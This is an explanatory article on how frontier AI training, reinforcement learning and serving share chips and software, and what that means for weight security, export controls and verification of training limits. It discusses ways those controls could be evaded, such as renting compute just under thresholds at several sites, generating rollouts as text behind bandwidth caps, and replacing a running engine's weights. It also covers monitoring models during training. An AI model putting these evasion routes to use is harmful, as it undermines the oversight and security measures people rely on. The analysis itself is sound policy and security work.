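# Do frontier AI models train and run on the same hardware and software, and what follows for security?

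## Training, serving and the security assumptions that separate them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. It is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training is computation that changes the weights, while inference uses them to produce output without changing them. Serving is inference that a company runs for its users or customers. A company may train models on a research cluster, where staff also test and experiment with them, and serve them on a serving cluster, whose machines answer requests from outside.

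Model weights have to be on both training and serving clusters. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) explains that users need to send requests to machines that hold the weights, and researchers need the weights on research machines to develop new models. Each copy is a target for thieves. OpenAI contrasts weights, which have to be online to be used, with the secret keys of root certificate authorities (the bodies that vouch for the identity of websites), which can stay offline permanently. Much security planning therefore relies on the differences between the two kinds of cluster, and how much they differ depends on what the machines in each are doing.

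### A training step and an inference step

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each training step starts with a batch of text. In the forward pass, the machines run the text through the layers of the network, multiplying by the weights, to get a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the tokens that really came next and computes the loss, a single number that measures the error. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and computes a gradient for each weight, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The optimizer, which is the rule for turning gradients into changes, then updates every weight, shifting it a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The next step repeats this with a new batch.

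Adam, one of the most popular optimizers, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradients and one of their squares. It computes the change to the weight from both averages rather than from the latest gradient alone. These averages, called the optimizer state, greatly affect the cost of training, but inference does not use them.

Inference uses only the forward pass but repeats it many times. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, divides inference into two phases. During prefill, the machines process the whole prompt in parallel and store some intermediate results for each token, known as the key-value cache. During generation, they produce one token, append it to the text, and run the model again for the next one, using the cache to avoid reprocessing earlier tokens. A conversation changes the cache but not the weights.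 The cache can be large. For Llama 2 13B, an older model with 13 billion weights, a single sequence of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 GB, so four sequences of that length take more memory than the model's 26 GB of weights.

### Operations and memory

The usual estimates of training and inference compute follow from the steps above. Let N be the number of weights used to process one token. The forward pass does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 2N operations per token. The backward pass computes gradients for the weights and for each layer's inputs, and the input gradients are then used to compute the gradients in the preceding layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so together they add about 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token and inference about 2N. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used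 this rule, and *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for code, derives it in the same way.

Attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, requires additional compute that grows with the length of the text. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, attention uses more compute than the rest of training only when the text's length in tokens is more than eight times the model's width, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. The 6N rule therefore undercounts the compute needed to train on very long documents.

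In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, N counts only the weights active for that token. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an open model of this type from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32.6 billion are active for any one token. By the rules, a training token takes about 196 billion operations and an inference token about 65 billion. Pre-training on 15.5 trillion tokens comes to roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and serving would match that once the model had processed about 46.5 trillion tokens, three times as many.

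Memory, unlike computation, depends on all the weights, because any expert may be needed for the next token. The standard accounting comes from Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still adopts it. It applies to mixed-precision training, which does the heavy multiplication with 16-bit numbers but keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, since many small updates would otherwise vanish in rounding. For a model with one trillion weights the sums are these:

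| What the machines hold | Bytes per weight | One trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of the gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| **Training, total** | **16** | **16 TB** |
| **Inference at 8 bits** | **1** | **1 TB** |
| **Inference at 4 bits** | **0.5** | **0.5 TB** |

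*K2-V2* (2025) describes training servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips of 141 GB each, or about 1.1 TB per server. One server could hold the 8-bit model with little room left for caches, while the training state would need fifteen. Even with enough memory, training can take too long to be practical. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that a trillion weights would fit on 1,024 of the chips then available, but that the training might take more than a year.

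Sixteen bytes per weight is a convention, and engineers can go below it. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compresses the master copy and the optimizer state, which reduces Adam to 7 bytes per weight, or 5 if the program discards each gradient right after using it. The paper's tests showed no measurable loss of quality, though the language models tested included some of around 8 billion weights and none near a trillion. Kimi K2's developers used a different optimizer, Muon, which keeps one running average instead of Adam's two. Applied Compute, a company that trains the later Kimi K3, keeps the optimizer state and gradients in the host computer's ordinary memory, which leaves only 2 bytes per weight on the chips.

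Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses. Their size depends on how much text the machines process at once. How To Scale Your Model estimates that training a 13-billion-weight model might take 40 GB for weights, 100 GB for optimizer state and around 2.5 TB for activations.

The inference figures are fairly close to those for real models. LMSYS (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format, which should take up 1,400 GB; the chipmaker AMD counts 1,561 GB to load for serving. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a minimum of 646 GB for its model at 8 bits and 370 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit figure is more than half the 8-bit figure because the developers converted only the expert blocks to 4 bits.

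### One model from first step to first user

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the history of an open model with 375 billion weights in unusual detail, while closed laboratories publish far less. The project is a good guide to the order of events, but it is not evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic arrange their machines.

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computation. The model learned to predict the next token over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material. During pre-training, the weights are spread across the memory of a training cluster, along with the gradients, optimizer state and activations. K2-V2 describes this arrangement for the project's previous model. At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights on disk. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues calculate that a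 standard Adam checkpoint takes 12 bytes per weight, because it includes the optimizer state needed to resume training. The optimizer changes the weights at every step, while people change them indirectly through the data and settings. Anyone who can write to the checkpoint store can also change the state from which training resumes.

Some changes to a model need no training step. At the end of pre-training, for example, the K2-Horizon team averaged the last few checkpoints into one, which requires only arithmetic on the saved files. The team then ran a shorter phase, called mid-training, on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, during which the maximum text length rose from 32,000 tokens to 512,000.

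Post-training then turns a text predictor into a model that can carry out tasks. The team used reinforcement learning to train five separate versions of the model, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each version worked on tasks in a practice environment, such as one with a search engine to query or a simulated customer to help. A program called the verifier scored the outcome of each attempt, and the training program adjusted the weights to favour what had scored well. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop of generation, assessment and training. A classic version of the loop uses four models, but the optimizer changes only two of them: the model being trained and a critic that estimates how well it will do. The other two, which score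 the answers and provide a baseline, stay frozen.

During reinforcement learning, the weights are present wherever the model generates its rollouts (the outputs that the training program scores and uses to update the model) and wherever the optimizer runs. The optimizer still changes the weights, but the verifier and the environment now influence the direction of the change. After 4.7 days of reinforcement learning, the team merged the five versions into a single model, which took a few minutes, and then spent another 8.6 days training it on worked demonstrations.

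Testing runs alongside all these stages. A test is inference, so it doesn't change the weights, but the machines that run it need a copy of them. The results affect the model later, when staff use them to choose the next round of data or training.

The finished weights of K2-Horizon take up 758 GB, at 2 bytes per weight. Before serving a model, a company may quantise its weights, which means storing them in fewer bits. The K2-Horizon team released both 8-bit and 4-bit builds. The conversion program rewrites the weight files on whatever machine runs it, and the result is close to the original but not identical. In the A.X K2 report, moving from 8 to 4 bits lowered the average score on eleven tests from 78.95 to 78.19. The score on one set of school mathematics problems fell by 2.5 points, while the score on a coding test rose by 1.2. In K2-Horizon's description of the model's lifecycle, the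 safety check comes last, after the work on efficient inference.

In the last stage, serving, the operator copies the files to the serving machines, which load them into chip memory at start-up and hold them there. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM*, a proposal for hiding weights from thieves, that the parameters "are never modified" during inference. They contrast this with training, where the weights change constantly but stay on a few tightly managed clusters. This is a general description meant to motivate a defence, and is not based on a survey of laboratories. Handling an ordinary request does not change the weights, but the operator can still replace the files with a new version, and so could an intruder with the operator's access. Anyone can download and retrain a copy of an open model such as K2-Horizon.

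### Five assumptions

A security measure can lean on this sequence in at least five ways. The labels are home-made, not established terms.

The *fixed-weights assumption* is that a served model's weights do not change between announced releases. In its account of security for the OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI lists reviews that take place before it deploys a new model. Reviews at that point will catch a change in the weights if it arrives as a new deployment.

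Any decision to release a model based on a test result relies on the *same-model assumption*, which is that the model users reach behaves like the one that was tested. Suppose a laboratory finds that the 16-bit version of a model refuses to help with dangerous biology, and then serves a 4-bit version. The finding applies to the 4-bit version only if the conversion did not change that behaviour.

The *separate-access assumption* is that a break-in on either the training side or the serving side does not give access to the other. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a security architecture for its research supercomputers, and a company might add a rule to such an architecture that passwords for the serving cluster do not work on the research machines. An incident team that finds an intruder on the serving machines and resets only the serving passwords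 also relies on this assumption.

The *passive-training assumption* is that a model still in training does not act on anything outside its cluster. A company relies on this assumption if it starts monitoring a model for attempts to break into other systems only when it releases the model.

The *limited-hardware assumption* is that machines bought or permitted for inference cannot do useful training. An export rule could rely on this assumption by allowing a buyer enough hardware to run a large model but not the larger amount needed to train one. The assumption is appealing because training needs much more memory than inference. By the sixteen-byte convention, a buyer whose single server is just large enough to hold a trillion-weight model at 8 bits would need fourteen more servers to hold the same model during training.

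## Whether training and inference need different chips

The fourteen extra servers in that example could be the same type as the first. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, so a chip that does one well can usually do the other. But the two tasks strain different parts of the chip, and some companies now design separate chips for each.

### Arithmetic and memory bandwidth

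How fast a chip runs a model depends mainly on its arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Chipmakers quote arithmetic speed in PFLOPS, or quadrillions of operations per second. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes the chip can move each second from its main memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives peak compute and memory bandwidth for two new tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. TPU 8t, meant for large-scale pre-training, peaks at 12.6 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers and reads 6,528 GB per second from memory. TPU 8i, meant for generating tokens, peaks at 10.1 PFLOPS and reads 8,601 GB per second.

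Suppose two TPU 8i chips, with 288 GB of memory each, hold a trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight and generate a token for one user. If the model uses all its weights for every token, the chips have to read 500 GB from memory, which takes about 29 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes two operations per weight, or about 0.1 milliseconds in total at peak speed. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

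Serving software reduces this waste by generating tokens for many users at once, reading each weight once and applying it to every sequence in the batch. With B sequences, each weight is used in 2B operations. Since a 4-bit weight is half a byte, that makes 4B operations per byte read. TPU 8t can do about 1,930 operations in the time it takes to read one byte (12.6 × 10¹⁵ divided by 6,528 × 10⁹), and TPU 8i can do about 1,174. Dividing by four gives the batch size at which memory stops being the limit, about 480 sequences on TPU 8t and 290 on TPU 8i. Faster arithmetic doesn't help with smaller batches.

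Arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, usually limits training, provided the network between the chips keeps up. The forward pass handles all the tokens of a document together, so a single document of 8,192 tokens uses each weight 8,192 times each time it is read from memory, and a training batch contains many documents. The same is true of prefill, when a serving machine processes a user's prompt.

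The batch sizes above leave out the key-value cache. Every sequence has its own cache, so a larger batch means more cache to read, and with long conversations generation can stay limited by memory however many users share the machine. Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches. A large batch on Kimi K2 will use nearly all the experts, so the chips read all the weights, but they do arithmetic with only about one in 32 of them for each token. The batch needed to keep the arithmetic circuits busy is therefore about 32 times larger, or roughly 15,400 sequences on TPU 8t and 9,400 on TPU 8i.

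### What the chipmakers build

Google's previous TPU, Ironwood, handled both training and inference. According to Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google expected demand for inference to rise and decided that customers would benefit from a specialised chip for each job. Microsoft has taken a similar approach with Maia 200, which *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) describes as the company's first chip optimised specifically for inference. The table combines the figures from Gupta and Mugazambi with those in Microsoft's *Maia 200*. The rows for operations per byte and batch size are calculated from those figures.

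| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | Maia 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose, according to the maker | Large-scale pre-training | Sampling, serving and reasoning | Inference |
| Peak speed at 4 bits | 12.6 PFLOPS | 10.1 PFLOPS | Over 10 PFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s | 7,000 GB/s |
| Operations per byte read | 1,930 | 1,174 | About 1,430 |
| Batch size where memory stops being the limit (4 bits, no cache) | 480 | 290 | About 360 |
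| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB | 216 GB |
| Memory on the processor itself | 128 MB | 384 MB | 272 MB |
| Largest group on the chips' own network | 9,600 | 1,152 | 6,144 |

Each TPU 8i chip has 80% of the arithmetic speed of a TPU 8t chip and about 1.3 times the memory bandwidth. Their networks differ much more. TPU 8t chips are connected in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, which suits training dense models, where chips typically exchange data with their neighbours. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, a token may have to reach an expert on any chip. The longest route in a grid of 1,024 chips takes 16 hops. Gupta and Mugazambi say the TPU 8i layout cuts this to seven.

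Neither Google chip is restricted to one job. Vahdat writes that "both chips can run various workloads", and Gupta and Mugazambi describe TPU 8i as optimised for both post-training and serving. Google Cloud's current product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, labels it "Optimized for inference and reinforcement learning". Reinforcement learning suits the same chip as serving because a large part of the work is generating rollouts, which takes the same computation as generating tokens for a user. So Google has divided its chips by type of computation, and a laboratory that followed its advice would have TPU 8i chips in both its research and serving clusters.

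Google's other new systems make the division between training and inference chips even less clear. Google Cloud lists a third system, TPU 8tx, for confidential inference and small-scale training, and a fourth, TPU 8i Max, with double the arithmetic and memory bandwidth of TPU 8i. It marks all four as "coming soon", so its cloud customers still rent Ironwood and older chips, which do both training and inference.

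Microsoft also plans to use Maia 200, which it markets as an inference accelerator, both to run existing models and to help produce its next ones. The chip will serve models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Microsoft's Superintelligence team will use it for reinforcement learning and to generate synthetic data (text written by a model for training later ones).

### One laboratory, several kinds of chip

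Anthropic (2026) gives the clearest public statement from a frontier laboratory. It wrote in April that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and matches each workload to the chips that suit it best. Trainium, despite its name, is therefore also an inference chip. Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* reports that Anthropic listed AMD's GPUs as a fourth family in a later public filing. In that filing, Anthropic describes its computing capacity as "a single, fungible pool", with software that sends work wherever it is most productive.

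This is good evidence that the chip families overlap, but weaker evidence that the individual machines do, because Anthropic could train on one group of TPUs, serve from another, and still describe its capacity in these words. According to Mint, the industry analyst Patrick Moorhead told Business Insider that moving work between chip families remains difficult, particularly for training. A company may therefore keep a long training run on the chips it started on while it spreads serving over several kinds.

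Anthropic has a financial reason to keep its chips flexible. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with most of it spent on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. If demand for Claude jumps, research machines that can also serve customers are valuable. But Anthropic is also moving towards specialised hardware. *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the company is helping to design its own inference chip, with Samsung as the reported manufacturer. If that chip is poor at training, Anthropic's serving and research machines will differ more than they do now.

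### Training on inference chips

To train a model, a chip has to run the backward pass, which uses the same kind of multiplication as the forward pass, and write new weights to memory. A chip with a model's weights fixed in its circuits at the factory could not retrain that model, and a tamper-resistant controller could in principle block training on an ordinary chip. TPU 8i and Maia 200 are general matrix-multiplication chips tuned towards generation, and they have neither restriction.

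By a rough estimate, a buyer could repeat the pre-training of Kimi K2 (about 3 × 10²⁴ operations) in 34 days on a full group of 1,024 active TPU 8i chips. By the convention of sixteen bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model needs 16 TB during training, excluding activations, which fits in the memory of 56 chips. If training uses 16-bit arithmetic at a quarter of the 4-bit speed, and the chips spend 40% of their time on useful work, each chip achieves a tenth of its advertised peak and the group does about 10¹⁸ operations per second.

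The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the chips' network might lower it further. A model that took a hundred times as much computation would need more than nine years on the same group. Machines bought for inference can still do useful training, so the limited-hardware assumption is wrong about kinds of chip. It is more accurate about quantity, because a buyer with a few hundred chips of any kind cannot pre-train the largest models in a reasonable time. Post-training usually needs much less computation than pre-training, and much of that computation is generation, which TPU 8i does best.

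### Export rules

American export controls once rested on something like the limited-hardware assumption. The controls of October 2022 applied to a chip only if it was both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. Large training runs depend on those exchanges, so a chip with slower links seemed less dangerous. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links but nearly all the arithmetic speed of the restricted chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, which has 671 billion weights, on 2,048 H800s. By then, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had dropped the test of link speed and relied on measures of arithmetic performance.

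The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. TPU 8t scores about 50,400, and TPU 8i and Maia 200 each score about 40,000, so a chip designed for inference gets almost no relief.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) later extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use. In January 2026 the Bureau (2026) relaxed its policy for China and Macau, but only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, such as Nvidia's H200. It now reviews applications to export these chips case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the applicant meets certain conditions.

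The bandwidth ceiling matters because a chip with modest arithmetic speed can still be excellent at generating tokens if its memory is very fast. If only TPP were capped, a manufacturer could build such a chip for serving models and producing rollouts. A chip just under both January ceilings would have about half the arithmetic speed of TPU 8i and three-quarters of its bandwidth. A buyer could make up the difference by buying more chips.

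A newer rule on rented computing power is meant to stop companies from avoiding the controls by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026 suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their parent companies, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. TechCrunch calculated that 12 million TPP is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

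The threshold makes no general allowance for inference. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule covers customers who train models for restricted companies or provide models to them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes one exception based on use, for commercial recommender systems such as those that suggest products in an online shop. The exception excludes any system that generates new content, so a data centre that only answers chatbot requests counts in full. Morrison Foerster note that a later switch to supplying a restricted company above the threshold also needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export.

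This is a sounder basis for a rule than asking buyers whether they intend to train. But a customer just below the threshold of 12 million TPP, or 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, could still repeat Kimi K2's pre-training in about four months at 40% utilisation. The treatment of separate sites may be a bigger weakness. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to linked ones, which WilmerHale describe as centres that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". A developer could rent just under the limit at each of five sites, use them all to generate synthetic data, and collect the text afterwards. The sites would barely need to communicate, and it is unclear whether the Bureau would count them as linked.

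The rule may also change. The Bureau is taking public comments until January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale questions whether the Bureau has the legal authority to regulate the provision of computing power itself, since Congress has not passed a bill that would grant that authority.

### Verifying an agreement to limit training

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would also need a way to let each other use existing models without letting each other train larger ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider ways to check that a country's known data centres are not doing a large training run. They find it especially promising to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything outside. That connection can carry the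 tokens of ordinary inference but is too slow for training gradients.

The method works because text takes up far less data than gradients. If 128 chips together generate a million tokens per second, at 4 bytes per token, they need an outside connection of 4 MB per second. The 16-bit gradients of a trillion-weight model take up 2 TB, so sending them once over that connection would take almost six days, and a conventional training run exchanges gradients at every step. Inspectors could enforce the limit by checking the cables, without seeing the operator's code.

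Developers can reduce this traffic. If they compressed the updates a hundredfold and exchanged them only every hundred steps, each exchange would take about an hour and a half, though the model might learn less well. Scher and Thiergart consider progress in distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, a serious problem for verification. They warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

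A permitted group could also train a model by itself. If the 128 chips were TPU 8i, they would have nearly 37 TB of memory, enough to train a trillion-weight model with room for activations. On the same assumptions as before, they could repeat Kimi K2's pre-training in about nine months, or continue training an existing model on 1% as many tokens in less than three days. The bandwidth limit would not prevent this, because no gradients would leave the group.

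Reinforcement learning weakens the limit further. The groups can generate rollouts and send them out as text, which looks much like normal output, while a separate cluster runs the optimizer. The slow connection does delay the return of the new weights. At 4 MB per second, a 4-bit copy of a trillion-weight model takes about 35 hours to arrive, so the rollouts would come from an out-of-date version of the model. Inspectors would need to limit incoming as well as outgoing traffic, and check that nobody brings in the weights on a disk. Generating synthetic data avoids this delay, because the model that writes it can stay the same throughout.

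Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training but acknowledge that agreements may later have to cover inference or post-training. They also suggest inference-only chips, whose development they say would have to begin early, and a secure processor beside each AI chip that could control which other chips it communicates with. They estimate that developers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Either device could stop a serving cluster from running the optimizer. To stop the cluster from producing training data for another one, inspectors would also need to know where its output goes.

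## Inference inside the training loop: reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training material, so the training run includes a lot of inference. Developers usually run this inference with the same software they use to serve customers, and they have to keep copying the weights into that software as training changes them.

### One iteration

The loop starts when a controller program draws a batch of tasks and sends them to an inference engine, the software that runs a model efficiently. vLLM and SGLang are widely used open-source engines. The engine then generates several attempts, called rollouts, for each task, as Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues describe in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). In an example from Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source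 reinforcement-learning libraries, eight attempts at each of 64 prompts make 512 rollouts.

If the task involves tools, the model takes turns with an environment, such as a sandbox (an isolated workspace) containing a code repository. The model writes a command, the environment runs it and returns the result, and the model continues from there. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 to 50 turns for SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks.

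A grader then scores each rollout. The grader can be a program that runs tests on the model's code, or another language model. The training program, or trainer, converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others. GRPO, a common method, subtracts the task's average score from each rollout's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The trainer then changes the weights to make the tokens in the successes more likely and the tokens in the failures less likely. If all eight rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

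Finally, the trainer copies the new weights to the engine, a step called weight synchronisation, and the next batch begins.

### How much of the work is generation

Generation usually takes the most time, because the engine produces each rollout one token at a time. Hugging Face estimates that a model with 32 billion weights would need about 3.7 hours on one Nvidia H100 to generate 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each. A few slow rollouts can also hold up a whole batch. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B in which 99% of the requests finished within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds.

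The share of step time spent on rollouts depends on the model and the task. In the same paper, it averaged 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% for Qwen3-32B on fairly short responses and 58% on longer ones, and they cite earlier measurements from about 70% to over 90%. Tools add other delays. When Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench, a successful step took 366 seconds on average, with 54% spent on generation, 23% on the training computation, and 15% on starting the coding environments. When environments failed, the average rose to 513 seconds.

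Developers who give each stage its own chips tend to assign more of them to rollouts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Reflection's open model with 501 billion weights. Its reinforcement learning run used up to 1,920 GPUs for the trainer and 8,576 for inference, and produced over 100 million rollouts in four weeks, or about 41 per second. Gao and colleagues report a week-long run at Alibaba with five times as many GPUs for generation as for training. *Olmo 3* (2025), *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describe smaller runs that also used more chips for rollouts. A node in the table is one server, usually with eight GPUs.

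| Model | Training | Rollouts | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 1,920 GPUs | 8,576 GPUs | 1 : 4.5 | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Model for Alibaba's Qoder | Over 3,000 GPUs in all | | 1 : 5 | Gao and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2 nodes | 7 nodes | 1 : 3.5 | *Olmo 3* |
| Olmo 3 32B | 8 nodes | 20 nodes | 1 : 2.5 | *Olmo 3* |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 1 node | 3 nodes | 1 : 3 | Yao and He |
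| Instella-MoE | 8 GPUs | 16 GPUs | 1 : 2 | *Instella-MoE Technical Report* |

Chip counts understate how much more compute goes to inference than to training if the trainer is often idle. Olmo 3's trainer spent 75% of its time waiting for data. The Olmo 3 report estimates that inference used about 14 times as much compute as training for the 7B model and five times as much for the 32B model. The 32B figure looks low. Its eight training nodes, working a quarter of the time, would do the work of two full-time nodes, so the 20 inference nodes would have used ten times as much compute if they were always busy.

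These figures come from open projects and Alibaba, and closed laboratories may divide their machines differently. But any laboratory that trains a model on its own attempts needs machines to generate those attempts.

### Shared chips or separate pools

In a colocated system, training and generation take turns on the same chips. SGLang's documentation describes a sleep function for this. While the trainer works, the function frees the memory used by the engine's weights and key-value cache without shutting the engine down. Copying new weights is quick because they are already on the right chips. The drawback is that the two stages can't run at the same time.

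The alternative is to give each stage its own pool of chips, which also lets the developer choose different hardware for each. *Weave* (Wu, Cao et al., 2026) generates rollouts on Nvidia's H20 and trains on its H800. The H20 has 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed, but it has about 1.2 times the memory bandwidth and costs about a third as much per hour.

However, cheaper inference chips are not always better for rollouts. When a rollout has many turns, the engine has to process the environment's responses and a growing history, and this prefill work needs fast arithmetic. Gao and colleagues compared two H800s with six H20s, which cost about the same. On a game with many turns, the H800s took as little as 0.53 times as long as the H20s, while on mathematics problems with few turns and long answers, the H20s took between 0.49 and 0.79 times as long as the H800s. A laboratory that trains agents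 may therefore want chips nominally meant for training in its rollout pool.

Separate pools can also waste money if updates are synchronous, because the engine waits for the new weights before it starts the next batch, and each pool sits idle while the other works. In Wu and colleagues' test, separate pools cost $940 an hour and a colocated system cost $710 for the same workload. Their system, Weave, fills the gaps by training one model while another generates rollouts. The ratios they report put its cost at about $510 an hour. To switch quickly, Weave keeps the state of several jobs in each machine's ordinary memory, so an intruder who took over one of these machines might reach weights from several models.

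Asynchronous updates also avoid the waiting, because the engine keeps generating while the trainer works on earlier rollouts. Some rollouts therefore come from weights that are one or more updates old. Developers can discard rollouts that are too old, give older ones less influence on the update, or limit how many rollouts wait in the queue.

Sources disagree about whether synchronous or asynchronous training is standard. Hugging Face calls asynchronous training the dominant approach for post-training at scale, but it chose to survey libraries built around that approach. Wu and colleagues write that production systems have settled on synchronous updates, because old rollouts can make the model worse. But Gao and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers and also work with Alibaba, used asynchronous updates in their production run, so Alibaba apparently uses both methods. That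 run set a limit of one on how far rollouts could lag behind.

### Copying weights into a running engine

With separate pools, the trainer has to send new weights to the engine over a network. Gao and colleagues found that the 61 GB of weights for Qwen3-32B took about 30 seconds to reach the inference cluster over an ordinary network connection, and 9 seconds over a faster one that lets machines access each other's memory directly.

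Each training library used to have its own code for this. In May 2026 vLLM's developers announced a standard interface, which Hao, Hegde and colleagues, in *Native RL APIs in vLLM*, divide into four phases:

1. **Initialisation.** The trainer and the inference workers open a communication channel. This happens once, before the training loop begins.
2. **Start.** After one or more training steps, the engine prepares to receive weights.
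3. **Update.** The trainer sends all or some of the weights. It can repeat this phase to send a large model in pieces.
4. **Finish.** The engine does any remaining processing, such as quantising the new weights to 8 bits.

The weights can travel between separate GPUs or pass through shared memory on the same GPU. Before an update, the operator pauses generation by having the engine abort its current requests, wait for them to finish, or freeze them and continue after the update. If the engine freezes a request, one model version generates the beginning of the rollout and a newer version generates the rest. PipelineRL, one of the libraries in Hugging Face's survey, swaps the weights between tokens, with a gap of a few milliseconds.

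The team behind the Prime-RL library tested the vLLM interface on GLM-5.1, a large open model. The engine generated rollouts with an 8-bit version of the model on 16 nodes of eight H200s each, while the trainer used those rollouts to update a 16-bit version on another 16 nodes. The software converted between the two formats at every update. The run remained stable for more than 100 steps, and the model's test results improved.

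This traffic makes it harder to protect the weights. A common way to catch theft is to look for unusually large transfers, but here the trainer routinely sends out a full copy of the weights. A strict limit on data leaving the trainer would stop the run, so the limit has to go around both pools together. Whoever controls the interface can also replace the weights of a running engine, so access to it matters, as a later section discusses.

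### When the trainer and the engine disagree

The trainer and the engine can give the same token different probabilities even when they load the same weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows this with Qwen3-8B's answer to a mathematics problem. After the words "The problem states", the engine's most likely next token was "that". The trainer's most likely next token was a colon followed by a blank line, with a probability of about 56%.

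The cause is rounding. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has so few digits that 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces these errors but does not remove them. The trainer and the engine use different kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip), which can add the same numbers in different orders. Even a single kernel may change the order when the batch size changes, so a prompt's probabilities can depend on how many other requests the engine is handling.

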